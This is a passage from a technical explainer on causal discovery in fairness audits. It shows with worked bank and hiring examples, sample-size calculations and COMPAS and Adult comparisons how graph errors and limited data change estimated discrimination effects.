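If Y is a parent of A, then A cannot affect Y, and P(y | do(A = a)) is P(y). *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) gives the rule for both this case and the case where Y is not a parent of A.

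Every probability on the right-hand side comes from the observed distribution. We need the graph only to identify A's parents. Given the true distribution, two graphs in which A has the same parents therefore imply the same total effect of A on every variable, even if they differ elsewhere. In the original bank example, A has no parents in the chain, so the total effect is the plain difference of 0.24. In both the fork and the reversed chain, A's only parent is C, so we compare applicants within each neighbourhood and find no difference.

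The data can sometimes determine the effect of A on Y even when A has an undirected edge. In a CPDAG, they do so if and only if no path that could run from A to Y starts with an undirected edge (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024, *Adjustment Identification Distance*). Suppose the bank also knows which school each applicant attended (D), and that the CPDAG is D – A → C ← E with C → Y. We can't tell whether school influences religion or religion influences the choice of school. But school is related to loans only through religion, so adjusting for school changes nothing, and the total effect is the same either way.

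Once we know A's parents, we can also use the data again to find its descendants. Given its parents, A is independent of every variable it cannot affect but remains dependent on its descendants. Conditioning on the parents doesn't block a directed path out of A, because the path cannot pass through a parent without forming a loop, and faithfulness rules out an exact cancellation. One independence test per variable is therefore enough to sort the features into descendants and non-descendants. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (2024) extends the test to MPDAGs, where a variable is a non-descendant of A in every graph of the class exactly when it is independent of A given A's known parents. For CPDAGs, *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sorts causes from non-causes using a few such tests and the edges around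 one variable, without learning the rest of the graph.

Interventional fairness sets the admissible features as well as A. The derivation removes one factor for each variable we set, so we also need to know the parents of the admissible features. These parent sets must also be compatible with one another. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) points out that the edges around the variables are enough to check this for a single intervention, but not for a joint one.

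### Effects along particular paths

Path-specific effects can change when an arrow far from A changes direction. Return to the hiring example, where sex (A) influences education (E) and a hobby (R), and give the company a numerical score Y = E + R + noise. Here are two models of the features:

- Education influences the hobby: E = A + U_E and R = 0.5E + U_R, where the background terms have variances 1 and 0.75.
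- The hobby influences education: R = 0.5A + U_R and E = 0.75A + 0.5R + U_E, where U_R has variance 1 and U_E has variance 0.75.

With Gaussian background terms, the two models imply the same distribution of sex, education and hobby. In both, sex (A) has no parents and its total effect on the score is 1.5. But suppose that only the path A → R → Y is unfair and that any path through education is legitimate, the rule Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues apply to paths containing an explaining variable. In the first model, sex affects the hobby only through education, so the unfair effect is 0. In the second, it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, a third of the total effect.

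The direct effect is less sensitive to an undecided arrow. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, shows that in a linear model, the coefficient on an arrow A → Y equals a regression coefficient if we adjust for variables that block every other path from A to Y and include no descendants of Y. If the decision comes last and there are no hidden common causes, regressing it on everything recorded earlier meets this condition, whatever the causal order of the earlier variables.

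### Counterfactuals for one person

For an individual counterfactual, abduction has to recover the background term of each descendant of A, and for that it uses the descendant's own equation and parents. An arrow between two features can therefore change the result. Suppose that for women (A = 0), education and hobby scores are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that for men (A = 1) both means are 1, the variances are still 1 and the correlation is 0.6. A woman scores 1 on both. If education influences the hobby, one model that fits is

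E = A + U_E

R = U_R for women, and R = 1 + 0.6U_E + 0.8U_R for men

Her background terms are both 1, so as a man she would have had an education score of 2 and a hobby score of 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. If the hobby influences education instead, the same equations with E and R exchanged fit the data equally well, and her education score as a man would be 2.4 and her hobby score 2. Software that hires anyone with a hobby score above 2.2 therefore discriminates against her in the first case but not in the second, even though being male raises the average hobby score by exactly 1 in both.

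This cannot happen in a linear model with additive noise. Suppose that every variable other than A is a weighted sum of its parents plus its own background term. Take any feature V and replace each descendant of A in its equation by that descendant's own equation. Repeat this until no descendants of A remain, which must happen eventually because the graph has no loops. Collecting the terms in A leaves

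V = τA + W

where W contains only background terms and variables that A cannot affect. Changing A does not change W. For a person with A = a and V = v, W is v − τa, so

V(a′) = τa′ + W = v + τ(a′ − a)

Averaging V(a′) over the population shows that τ is the total effect of raising A by one unit. Total effects depend only on A's parents, so every individual's counterfactual features do too. The predictor need not be linear, because it receives the same counterfactual inputs under every graph that gives A the same parents. For Bob in the tax example, the formula for V(a′) gives an income of 0.7, as the three steps did.

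Pearl (2007), in *Counterfactuals in linear systems*, proves a more general formula for cases where we know only some facts e about a person, and perhaps not even A:

E[V(a′) | e] = E[V | e] + τ(a′ − E[A | e])

An experiment by Valério and colleagues fits this result. They generated 1,000 records with a binary A and two continuous features, X1 and X2, learned graphs from 100 resamples of the training data, and computed each test person's counterfactual under every graph. With no background knowledge, they obtained 327 graphs. Depending on the graph, 0 to 60% of the people a logistic regression had rejected would have been accepted if A were changed from 0 to 1. Requiring A to come before both features narrowed the range to 50–67% and reduced the average variance of a person's score from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Restricting the order further changed little, with a variance of 0.0005, but this is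 not a demanding test because the extra restriction removed only 9 of the 109 remaining graphs.

### What each kind of graph error does

The graphs so far have all fitted the data, but a learned graph can also be wrong. The consequences depend on the error and on how the analyst uses the graph. The analyst can take A's parents from the graph and apply parent adjustment, or fit an equation for every variable and simulate the intervention, as Valério and colleagues do. The table applies both methods to the bank with its ten-point direct effect, except in the third and last rows.

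| Error | True total effect | Parent adjustment | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed at A: C → A becomes A → C | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Reversed at A: A → C becomes C → A | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reversed elsewhere: A → C → Y becomes A → C ← Y (no direct effect) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Missing: C → A | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Missing: A → C | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Missing: A → Y (with A → C) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
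| Extra: C → A (religion and neighbourhood independent) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Reversing the edge between A and C adds C's contribution to the total effect if C becomes a mediator, and removes it if C becomes a confounder. The contribution is the effect of C on loans times the difference in C between the groups, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in magnitude. Whether the reversal makes the bank look better or worse depends on the contribution's sign. Suppose the bank preferred the north, with P(Y = 1 | a, c) = 0.7 − 0.4c + 0.1a. The total effect would be −0.14 under A → C and 0.10 under C → A, so reversing the arrow would change which group appears to suffer discrimination.

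When the reversed edge is elsewhere in the graph, as in the third row, parent adjustment is unaffected, but simulation finds no effect because no directed path leads from religion to the loan any more. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* that one reversed edge between two ordinary features can lead an analyst to misclassify descendants of the protected attribute, A. An analyst who identifies descendants by following the arrows can make this mistake, but testing whether each feature depends on A given A's parents would expose it, since religion and loans are plainly dependent in the data.

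If the graph omits the edge between A and C, parent adjustment gives 0.34 and simulation gives 0.10 whichever way the true arrow points, so a disagreement between the two methods is a useful warning. If the graph omits A → Y, simulation understates the total effect and gives a direct effect of 0 instead of 0.10. It also inflates the indirect effect from 0.24 to 0.28, because the neighbourhood acts as a proxy for religion. Forbidding an edge has the same consequence as omitting it. When Valério and colleagues forbade the arrow from A to X1, the share of rejected people who would have been accepted fell from about 58% to 0.4%, with a range of only 0–6.7%. The range is narrow because of the assumption, so it is not evidence that the assumption is correct.

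Several missing edges can make parent adjustment fail even when the causal order is right. If all pairs among ten ordered variables are adjacent in the true graph but the learned graph is a simple chain, parent adjustment gives wrong answers for 64 of the 90 ordered pairs, according to a formula from Henckel and colleagues. Adjusting for all of a variable's ancestors in the learned graph instead of its parents gives no wrong answers, because the omitted parents are still among its ancestors in the chain.

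With unlimited data, extra arrows in a learned DAG do not bias the total effect, provided the DAG also contains every true arrow. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) gives an example with five variables, in which adding one arrow left all 20 effects of one variable on another correct, while reversing one arrow made eight wrong. Eight is the most that a single wrong edge can cause among five variables, because it changes the parents of at most two of them, and each has four possible outcome variables.

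Extra edges can do more harm in a CPDAG. Suppose the true graph is A → C ← E with C → Y, and the total effect of A on Y is 0.24. A false edge between A and E removes the v-structure that oriented A → C. Even if we know that Y comes last, C may now be a parent of A, so the possible effects are 0.24 and 0.

An error far from A can also change the direction of an arrow at A through the orientation rules. Suppose the truth is the fork A ← C → E with C → Y, and a faulty test finds A and E independent with nothing held fixed. PC then makes C a collider and draws A → C. The estimated total effect of religion on loans rises from 0 to 0.24, even though the skeleton is still correct and the only faulty test was between A and E, which are not adjacent.

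Leaving an uncertain edge undirected is usually safer than guessing its direction. *Use What You Know* (2026) tests a neural network that estimates causal effects from data and partial information about which variables are ancestors of which. Reversing some of that information made the estimates much worse very quickly, while withholding it made them worse only gradually.

### Reporting every possible effect

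If the class contains several graphs, we can compute the effect in each and report them all. This is the idea behind IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"). Maathuis and colleagues devised it to find genes that affect vitamin B2 production in a bacterium. They had measurements of gene activity but no experiments, and wanted to choose which genes to test in the laboratory.

IDA first estimates the CPDAG, usually with PC. It then lists the DAGs in the class and applies parent adjustment in each. Maathuis and colleagues assume that all variables are jointly Gaussian, so parent adjustment means regressing the outcome on the treatment and its parents and recording the treatment's coefficient. In their example, the CPDAG has the undirected edges X1 – X2, X1 – X4 and X2 – X3. Of the eight ways to orient them, four create new v-structures, so four DAGs remain. X1 has no parents in one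 of these DAGs, X2 as its only parent in two, and X4 as its only parent in one. This gives four possible effects of X1, two of them equal.

Listing every DAG soon becomes infeasible, so a local version of IDA looks only at the edges around the treatment. For each set of undirected neighbours, it checks whether making them all parents of the treatment would create a new v-structure there. In the example, X2 and X4 cannot both be parents because they are not adjacent. Maathuis and colleagues prove that a set passes this check exactly when some DAG in the class gives the treatment those parents. The local version therefore finds the same distinct effects as the full one, but it does not count how many DAGs imply each effect.

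*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) treats the missing counts as a loss, and gives a case where one set of parents accounts for six of ten DAGs. For fairness, the counts could mislead. In the original bank example, two of the three graphs give a total effect of 0, but this does not make the bank fair with probability two thirds. If the bank also records whether borrowers repay, and repayment depends only on the loan, the CPDAG becomes a line of four variables that represents four DAGs, only one of which has A → C. Adding repayment raises the share of graphs in which the bank is fair from two thirds to three quarters, even though repayment has no bearing on whether the bank is fair.

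The range of effects is more informative. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the true effect, and if all the values have the same sign, the true effect has that sign too. When the direct effect is ten points and the loan comes last in time, the total effect is either 0.10 or 0.34, so the bank disadvantages followers by at least ten points whichever direction the disputed arrow takes. Without the time order, two of the six graphs give 0.34, one gives 0.10 and three give 0, so the lower bound drops to 0. Later fairness methods apply the same idea to predictions.

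These bounds hold only if the CPDAG is right. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) notes that IDA is consistent for sparse graphs even with very many variables, so its estimates approach the correct values as the sample grows. In a limited sample, IDA's set of possible effects can exclude the true effect, and its output won't show the error. After the faulty test that turned the fork into a collider, IDA would report 0.24 as the only possible effect, although the true effect is 0.

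## What limited samples do to the learned graph

PC keeps or removes edges based on independence tests, which often fail to detect weak relations when there are few records. If the undetected relation is between the protected attribute and a feature, a model that uses the feature looks fairer than it is.

### How a correlation becomes an edge

The partial correlation of two variables is the correlation that remains after regressing both on the variables held fixed. For jointly Gaussian variables it is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent. In a sample it is almost never exactly zero, so PC needs a rule for when to treat it as zero. The usual rule is Fisher's z test, which Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, also use. It transforms the sample partial correlation r into

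z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With N records and m variables held fixed, √(N − m − 3) × z has approximately a standard normal distribution if the true value is zero. At a threshold of 0.01, PC keeps the edge if this quantity is above 2.576 or below −2.576, and otherwise deletes it. Solving for r gives the smallest sample correlation that saves an edge:

r_min = tanh(2.576 / √(N − m − 3))

| Records | Limit with nothing held fixed | Limit with ten variables held fixed | True correlation that PC finds 80% of the time |
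|---|---|---|---|
| 395 | 0.129 | 0.131 | 0.171 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.108 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.048 |

The last column is higher because a true correlation right at the limit has only an even chance of being detected. Holding more variables fixed barely changes the limit for Gaussian data, but it matters much more for categorical data. Ten yes-or-no variables can divide the records into 1,024 groups, and with 395 records most of those groups would be empty.

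At the bank whose officers favour non-followers by ten points in both parts of the city, the partial correlation between religion and loans, given the neighbourhood, is only 0.09. (Fisher's test is an approximation here because the variables are binary.) With 395 records, PC detects this dependence about 22% of the time. The rest of the time it deletes the edge between religion and loans, so the graph omits the officers' bias. With 5,000 records it almost always keeps the edge.

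The test treats two variables as independent unless the data show otherwise, so in a fairness audit the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects discrimination. With 395 records, a sample correlation of 0.12 counts as independence, although the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.02 to 0.22. An analyst can shift the burden by raising the significance threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, a sample correlation only has to exceed 0.065 to count as dependence, but PC would then keep about nine of the 45 possible edges among ten unrelated variables in its first round of tests.

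Weak links can also add up. Suppose ten features each differ between followers and non-followers by a fifth of a standard deviation, and are otherwise unrelated. Each has a correlation of 0.10 with religion, which the test misses 73% of the time with 395 records, so on average about seven of the ten appear unaffected by religion. If software averages those seven into a score, the learned graph will show no effect of religion on that score. But the groups' scores differ by 0.53 standard deviations, so if half of followers clear a cutoff, 70% of non-followers do.

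An easy safeguard in this case is to run the same test on the finished score and religion. Their correlation is 0.26, which the test would detect more than 99% of the time. If any of the recorded variables are causes of religion, the test has to hold them fixed.

### How a wrong test result spreads

A wrong test result can also make PC reverse arrows on edges it found correctly. Suppose parents' income (D) influences the neighbourhood (C), which in turn influences religion (A) and credit score (S). The neighbourhood has a correlation of 0.35 with both religion and credit score, so those two have a correlation of 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12 with each other. With 395 records, PC misses this correlation 55% of the time and treats A and S as independent with nothing held fixed.

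PC correctly omits the edge between A and S but records the wrong separating set. Because that set does not contain C, PC draws the v-structure A → C ← S. Meek's first rule then orients C – D as C → D. All three arrows point the wrong way, so religion, which actually affects nothing, appears to affect both the neighbourhood and parents' income.

If the true graph is instead the chain A → C → S, the same faulty test makes a model look fairer than it is. PC again produces A → C ← S, in which credit score is not a descendant of religion, so a predictor based on credit score is wrongly judged counterfactually fair.

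Such errors can contradict each other. If the chain continues to the loan (S → Y) with another correlation of 0.35, PC may also draw C → S ← Y. The edge between C and S then has an arrowhead at both ends, which no DAG allows. Chang and colleagues treat an output with such an edge or a loop as invalid. An analyst can tell from an invalid graph that something went wrong, but not from the three reversed arrows, which form a valid graph.

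A wrongly deleted edge also affects later tests, because PC conditions only on current neighbours. In *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) give an example in which A affects B, C and D, and B affects C and D, with coefficients chosen so that A's effects on C and D cancel. PC deletes the edges from A to C and D, so it never conditions on A when testing C against D, and it keeps a false edge between them.

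The original PC algorithm can give different results depending on the order of the columns in the dataset, because it deletes edges while it is still testing. A version called stable-PC deletes edges only after finishing all tests with a given number of variables held fixed. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that this makes results more reproducible but usually requires more tests.

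Another variant, conservative PC, addresses the false v-structures. It looks for every set of neighbours that separates two variables instead of stopping at the first. In the example with parents' income, it would find that A and S appear independent both with nothing held fixed and with C held fixed. The first result implies that C is a collider and the second implies that it isn't, so the algorithm marks the trio as ambiguous and leaves the edges undirected.

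Jahn and colleagues extend this approach and prove a guarantee for finite samples of linear Gaussian data, under a much weaker assumption than faithfulness. They measure the share of a learned graph's edges that one would have to delete before the graph implied no false dependence. If no variable has more than Δ neighbours, the expected share is at most

(Δ + 1) × α + p

α is the significance level, and p is the probability that a preliminary step misses part of an undirected graph of the dependences. With four neighbours and α = 0.01, the bound is 5% plus p. But the bound limits only false claims of dependence, and missing a real dependence is more dangerous for fairness. A graph with no edges meets the bound, and under that graph every model that does not use A directly counts as fair.

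### Score penalties

Score-based methods such as GES use no significance threshold, but the penalty in the score has a similar effect. Under the Bayesian information criterion, an edge between two otherwise unconnected Gaussian variables raises ln L by −(N/2) ln(1 − r²) and costs ½ ln N for the extra parameter. The edge therefore improves the score only if, approximately,

r² > (ln N) / N

For 395 records the limit is a correlation of 0.123, and for 5,000 it is 0.041. The form of the criterion in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues, 2022) gives the same limits when the noise variance is 1. Some software lets the analyst multiply the penalty. Valério and colleagues doubled it in their fairness audit, which used samples of 800. This raised the limit from 0.09 to 0.13, about what Fisher's test gives with 395 records.

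Score-based methods are less prone to the false v-structures, though. For the trio A, C and S, GES compares the v-structure with the alternatives. All of them have two edges, so the penalty is the same, and GES chooses the v-structure only if the sample correlation between A and S is smaller than their partial correlation given C. With the correlations above and 395 records, this happens in about one sample in ten, whereas PC gets the structure wrong in more than half.

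### What consistency promises

PC is pointwise consistent, which means that for any fixed distribution faithful to a DAG, the probability of finding the wrong equivalence class approaches zero as the sample grows. This holds if the tests are reliable in large samples and the threshold shrinks at a suitable rate. But the number of records PC needs depends on the distribution, which the analyst does not know.

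Uniform consistency would be more useful, because a single sample size would then limit the error for every distribution. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proves that no method that ever gives a definite answer can achieve it from faithfulness alone if there may be hidden common causes or if the time order is unknown. The result covers score-based and Bayesian methods as well as independence tests.

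In one example, smoking (X) and disease (Y) have a hidden common cause Z. All three variables have variance 1, and the equations are X = aZ + ε_X and Y = bX + cZ + ε_Y. The correlation between X and Y is then b + ac. It is exactly zero when b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, although smoking has a large effect on disease.

Faithfulness rules out exact cancellation but not near-cancellation. With c = −0.79, the correlation is 0.009, and an analyst would need about 144,000 records for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.01 threshold. With c = −0.799, the correlation is 0.0009, and the analyst would need about 14 million records. Both distributions are faithful, and in both the effect of smoking is still 0.72. For any sample size, some value of c makes the correlation too small to detect. If X were a protected attribute and Y a decision, the analyst would conclude that there was no discrimination.

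The same problem arises without hidden causes if the order of the variables is unknown. In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, Spirtes and Zhang (2014) cite a proof by Robins and colleagues that no uniformly consistent estimator of the equivalence class exists under the faithfulness assumption.

One response is to assume that the distribution is λ-strong-faithful. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, define this for Gaussian distributions to mean that every partial correlation the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. Under this assumption, methods like PC are uniformly consistent, however small λ is. They also consider a weaker assumption, that a small partial correlation implies a small direct effect. This allows arbitrarily weak arrows,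 but uniform consistency then requires a method that can return "no conclusion".

### How common near misses are

Exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are random, which is the usual defence of faithfulness, but near-cancellation is much more common. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) generated random linear models with coefficients uniform between −1 and 1 and looked for the smallest partial correlation that the graph did not force to be zero. For ten variables with two neighbours each on average, this correlation was below 0.001 in about 70% of models, below 0.01 in about 90%, and below 0.1 in nearly all. Even with 5,000 records, Fisher's test has a detection limit of 0.036.

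Weak arrows explain some of these violations. If the graph is a tree on p variables, Uhler and colleagues prove that the share of models violating λ-strong-faithfulness is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1). For ten variables and λ = 0.1, that is 61%. If the ten variables form a ring, association can travel between two variables along two paths and cancel, and the bound rises to 99%. Requiring every coefficient to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value greatly reduced the share of violations for trees but barely changed it for graphs with many rings.

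These percentages don't measure how often fairness conclusions are wrong. Real coefficients may not be uniformly distributed, and a single small partial correlation anywhere makes a model count as a violation. Ten variables give 11,520 partial correlations (45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets), and PC computes only some of them. Uhler and colleagues found the share of violations only slightly lower when they counted only adjacent variables and conditioning sets of the sizes PC uses. Still, many of the remaining violations may be too far from the protected attribute to change which features descend from it.

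Knowing the order of the variables removes the problem of cancellation, as long as there are no hidden common causes. Uhler and colleagues point out that for three ordered variables, the analyst only has to test whether each of the three coefficients is zero, holding earlier variables fixed. An indirect effect then cannot hide a direct effect of A on Y by cancelling it, but the direct effect can still be too weak to detect, as with the officers' ten-point bias. Time order therefore helps with limited samples as well as with undirected edges, although the tiers available in fairness studies usually don't specify the order of variables within each tier.

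### How many records and tests are enough

If one assumes a minimum strength for the relations, the required number of records has a simple form, at least for graphs without rings. *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing* (2025) proves that the best possible method needs a number of records proportional to

(ln d) / c^α

where d is the number of variables and c measures the strength of the weakest relation. The exponent α (not the significance level) depends on how hard it is to test independence for the type of data. For Gaussian data it is 2, so halving the strength quadruples the number of records needed, while going from ten variables to a hundred only doubles it. A version of PC achieves this rate. But graphs without rings have at most one path between any two variables, so effects cannot cancel. The formula therefore leaves out the cancellations that Uhler and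 colleagues found so common in other graphs.

The number of tests also matters because each one can introduce an error. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) shows that the minimum number needed by any method based on such tests grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by undirected edges in the CPDAG. It also gives an algorithm that comes close to this minimum. Chikahara warns that accumulated errors can undermine fairness guarantees and reduces the number of tests by grouping variables into clusters.

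### Using the same data twice

After learning a graph, the analyst estimates the effect of A and puts a confidence interval around it. If both steps use the same records, an ordinary 95% interval is too narrow. The algorithm tends to keep an edge when chance has made the correlation look large, and the same chance variation then exaggerates the estimated effect.

Gradu and colleagues demonstrate this with mutually independent variables, so every true effect is zero. They ran GES, picked a random edge from the learned graph and computed a 95% interval for its effect, counting an empty graph as a success. With ten variables, the interval missed the true value more than 5% of the time even with 10,000 records. At that sample size, the GES penalty allows an edge only if the sample correlation exceeds 0.030, which is above the 0.020 at which an ordinary 95% interval starts to exclude zero. Every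 interval the analyst computes is therefore wrong, and the error rate is the chance that at least one of the 45 pairs exceeds the GES threshold. That chance is about 10% with 10,000 records and 48% with 395.

Missed edges cause the opposite problem. If the learned graph has no path from A to the decision, the estimated effect is zero, with no interval. Zero was correct in Gradu and colleagues' experiment, but it would be wrong for a bank that does discriminate.

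The simplest remedy is to learn the graph from one half of the records and compute the interval from the other. This makes the interval 1.41 times as wide. It also makes the graph worse, because with 395 records the smallest detectable correlation rises from 0.129 to 0.183. One could also divide the permitted error of 5% by the number of possible graphs, which Valério and colleagues put at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten variables. The interval would then be almost five times as wide, if the normal approximation held that far into the tails.

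Gradu and colleagues instead add random noise to the scores while the algorithm selects the graph. The noise limits how much the graph can depend on any single record, and therefore how much bias the second use of the data can introduce. The analyst then computes an ordinary interval at a stricter error level. In the version that scores a fixed list of graphs, this level is

α̃ = (α − γ) × exp(−Nε²/2 − ε√(N ln(2/γ)/2))

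A smaller ε means more noise, and γ is a small part of the permitted error α, set aside by the analyst. With 500 records, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, setting ε to 0.025 gives an error level of 0.015 and an interval 1.25 times as wide. Setting ε to 0.15 reduces the noise and gives a better graph, but the interval is 2.6 times as wide. In experiments with equal interval widths, the noisy method chose the correct graph from five candidates more often than data splitting did in almost all settings.

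Chang and colleagues criticise the corrected interval because it covers the effect as the learned graph defines it, even if that graph is wrong. For example, if the learned graph misses an arrow from neighbourhood to religion at the bank with the biased officers, the interval is valid for an effect of 0.34 instead of the true effect of 0.10.

Chang and colleagues target the true effect by allowing for errors in the graph. They run PC many times, and in each run they replace every test statistic with a random draw from a normal distribution around its observed value, whereas bootstrapped audits resample the records. With enough runs, the draws in one of them should come close to the true values and produce the right graph. They discard invalid graphs, compute an interval for every DAG in each remaining equivalence class, and report the union. They allot half of the permitted 5% error to the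 graph, which leaves 2.5% for each interval and makes each one 14% wider even before they form the union.

The simulations used random graphs with ten variables, an average of seven neighbours per variable and a partly known time order. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 65% of the time at every sample size tested. The union's coverage reached about 95% with enough runs and a suitable test threshold. At the paper's recommended threshold, only about seven in 100 runs produced a valid graph. More runs improved coverage but widened the interval.

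In theory, the extra width disappears when every relation is strong enough for PC to find the same graph each time. By Chang and colleagues' formula, with 100 runs and 5,000 records, every nonzero partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.26. With 395 records, the threshold rises to 0.64. They regard this condition as very strong. Their coverage guarantee also assumes faithfulness and holds only as the sample grows, so it too gives no sample size that is enough for every distribution.

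For the bank with the ten-point bias, the union would have to include both directions of the arrow between religion and neighbourhood. With 395 records, the interval is about 0.23 to 0.45 if religion influences the neighbourhood and −0.03 to 0.23 if the neighbourhood influences religion. Together they range from no discrimination to a gap of 45 points. With 5,000 records, the intervals shrink to 0.31–0.37 and 0.06–0.14, both above zero, which is enough to establish that the bank disadvantages followers. More records would narrow each interval but could not show which direction is correct.

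## How far fairness conclusions diverge on real datasets

Nobody knows the true causal graph for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in Florida, or for Adult, a dataset on incomes. Researchers know the true graph only when they design it themselves, as they do when they simulate data for an invented bank. For real datasets, they can only learn graphs with different algorithms and compare the unfairness they measure using each graph. If the results differ, some of the graphs must be wrong, but all of them could be wrong even if the results agree, because the algorithms share many assumptions.

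### Four algorithms and five measures

Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues made this comparison with PC, GES and FCI, using a significance threshold of 0.01 for the independence tests, and with a method designed for fairness that learns a Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN). As they explain in their appendix, an SBCN has a separate node for each value of a variable, such as "female". The method draws an arrow from a to y if a does not come later than y and P(y | a) > P(y | not a), then uses the Bayesian information criterion to remove some of the arrows. A shared cause can also make y more likely given a, so an SBCN arrow is weaker evidence of influence than an arrow from the other algorithms.

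The only background knowledge was a tiered time ordering of the variables. The researchers also had to decide which mediators are proxies for the protected attribute and which are legitimate reasons for a difference.

| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Race | Sex |
| Outcome | Violent reoffending within two years | Income above $50,000 |
| First tier | Race, sex, age | Sex, age |
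| Second tier | Prior offences | Education, marital status |
| Last tier | Reoffending | Type of employer, weekly hours, income |
| Proxies | Age, sex | Age, marital status |
| Legitimate reasons | Prior offences | Education |

Two of the five measures estimate the total effect, and a third is the natural direct effect. One of the total-effect measures uses inverse propensity weighting, which makes the groups comparable by giving more weight to people whose race or sex is unusual given their confounder values. The other two measures are path-specific effects, called indirect discrimination when the path runs through proxies and explained discrimination when it runs through legitimate reasons, even if it also contains proxies. All five are positive when the protected group is worse off. Where an algorithm left edges undirected, Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues computed the measures for every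 orientation that creates no new v-structure and reported the range.

In both datasets, the outcome is something that happened to a person, not a prediction. An effect of race on recorded reoffending could come from policing or living conditions, and it does not show whether the COMPAS risk score treats defendants fairly.

### COMPAS

The PC algorithm connected race to both age and sex but could not orient either edge. Pointing both edges into race would create a new v-structure, so only three of the four possible graphs remain.

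| Orientation under PC | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|
| race → age, race → sex | 0.096 |
| race → age, sex → race | −0.018 |
| age → race, race → sex | −0.064 |

Reversing just the arrow between race and age changes the finding from indirect discrimination against non-white defendants to indirect discrimination in their favour. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues call this a form of Simpson's paradox, in which conditioning on a variable reverses a conclusion.

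The reversal is somewhat suspect, though. In PC's graphs, age and sex are independent given race. If their effects on reoffending were additive, the value with both as mediators would be the sum of the other two, −0.018 − 0.064 = −0.082, but the reported value is 0.096. Either age and sex interact very strongly or the estimates are unstable. The reported ranges reflect only uncertainty about the orientation of the edges, so they would not reveal an unstable estimate.

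The total effect also varies. The total effect equals the raw gap between the groups, 0.125, if race has no causes. Only FCI allowed both age and sex to be causes of race. In that case, the effect runs only directly and through prior offences, and it falls to 0.050.

The algorithms also disagree about whether race directly affects reoffending. PC and FCI draw this arrow, but GES and SBCN do not. The researchers treat a direct effect as always unfair, so this edge alone can decide the verdict. The algorithms probably disagree because the relation is weak and barely detectable. In Gaussian data with 6,000 records, about the size of COMPAS, Fisher's test at the 0.01 threshold keeps an edge if the correlation exceeds 0.033, while the Bayesian information criterion requires about 0.038. A correlation between those values would count as direct discrimination under PC but not under GES. COMPAS mixes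 categorical and continuous variables, so the real limits differ, but the two rules can still disagree in the same way. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, warn that learning a whole graph from a limited sample can be too unstable for robust conclusions about fairness, and propose learning only part of it.

### Adult

On the Adult dataset of 32,561 people, PC and FCI returned the same graph with two undirected edges, sex – age and education – marital status. The second edge must point from education to marital status, because the reverse would create a new collider. Indirect discrimination under these two algorithms ranges from −0.003 to 0.184, and the whole range therefore comes from the direction of the edge between sex and age. If sex causes age, age becomes a proxy through which sex affects income. If age causes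 sex, the only path that counts as indirect discrimination runs through marital status, and its effect is almost zero.

GES also left the edge between sex and age undirected. The total effect of sex is 0.196 if sex causes age and 0.157 if age causes sex. Both values imply that women are worse off.

A more serious disagreement remains even when the algorithms agree on that edge. If age is assumed to cause sex, PC and FCI give −0.003 for indirect discrimination and 0.132 for explained discrimination, a total of 0.129. GES gives 0.119 for indirect and 0 for explained discrimination. The algorithms nearly agree on how much of the income gap runs through education and marital status, but GES classifies all of it as unfair, while PC and FCI classify all of it as legitimate.

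The conclusions differ because the graphs do. In the GES graph, sex affects income only through marital status. The PC and FCI graphs add two paths through education, and any path through education counts as explained. An employer accused of discrimination would prefer the PC graph to the GES graph.

In the GES graph with age as a cause of sex, the only causal path from sex to income runs through marital status, so the total effect should equal the indirect discrimination. But the reported total effect is 0.157 and the indirect discrimination is 0.119. Some of the spread between measures must therefore come from estimation rather than from the graphs.

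### Arrows that nobody would defend

A person's race does not influence their age or sex, and their sex does not influence their age. Yet every graph in the PC class for COMPAS contains race → age or race → sex. The tiers did not rule out these arrows because race, sex and age are all in the first tier. The following table shows what remains if we reject these arrows.

| Measure | All orientations | Without the indefensible arrows |
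|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, total effect | 0.050 to 0.125 | 0.050 (FCI only) |
| COMPAS, indirect discrimination | −0.064 to 0.096 | 0 (FCI only) |
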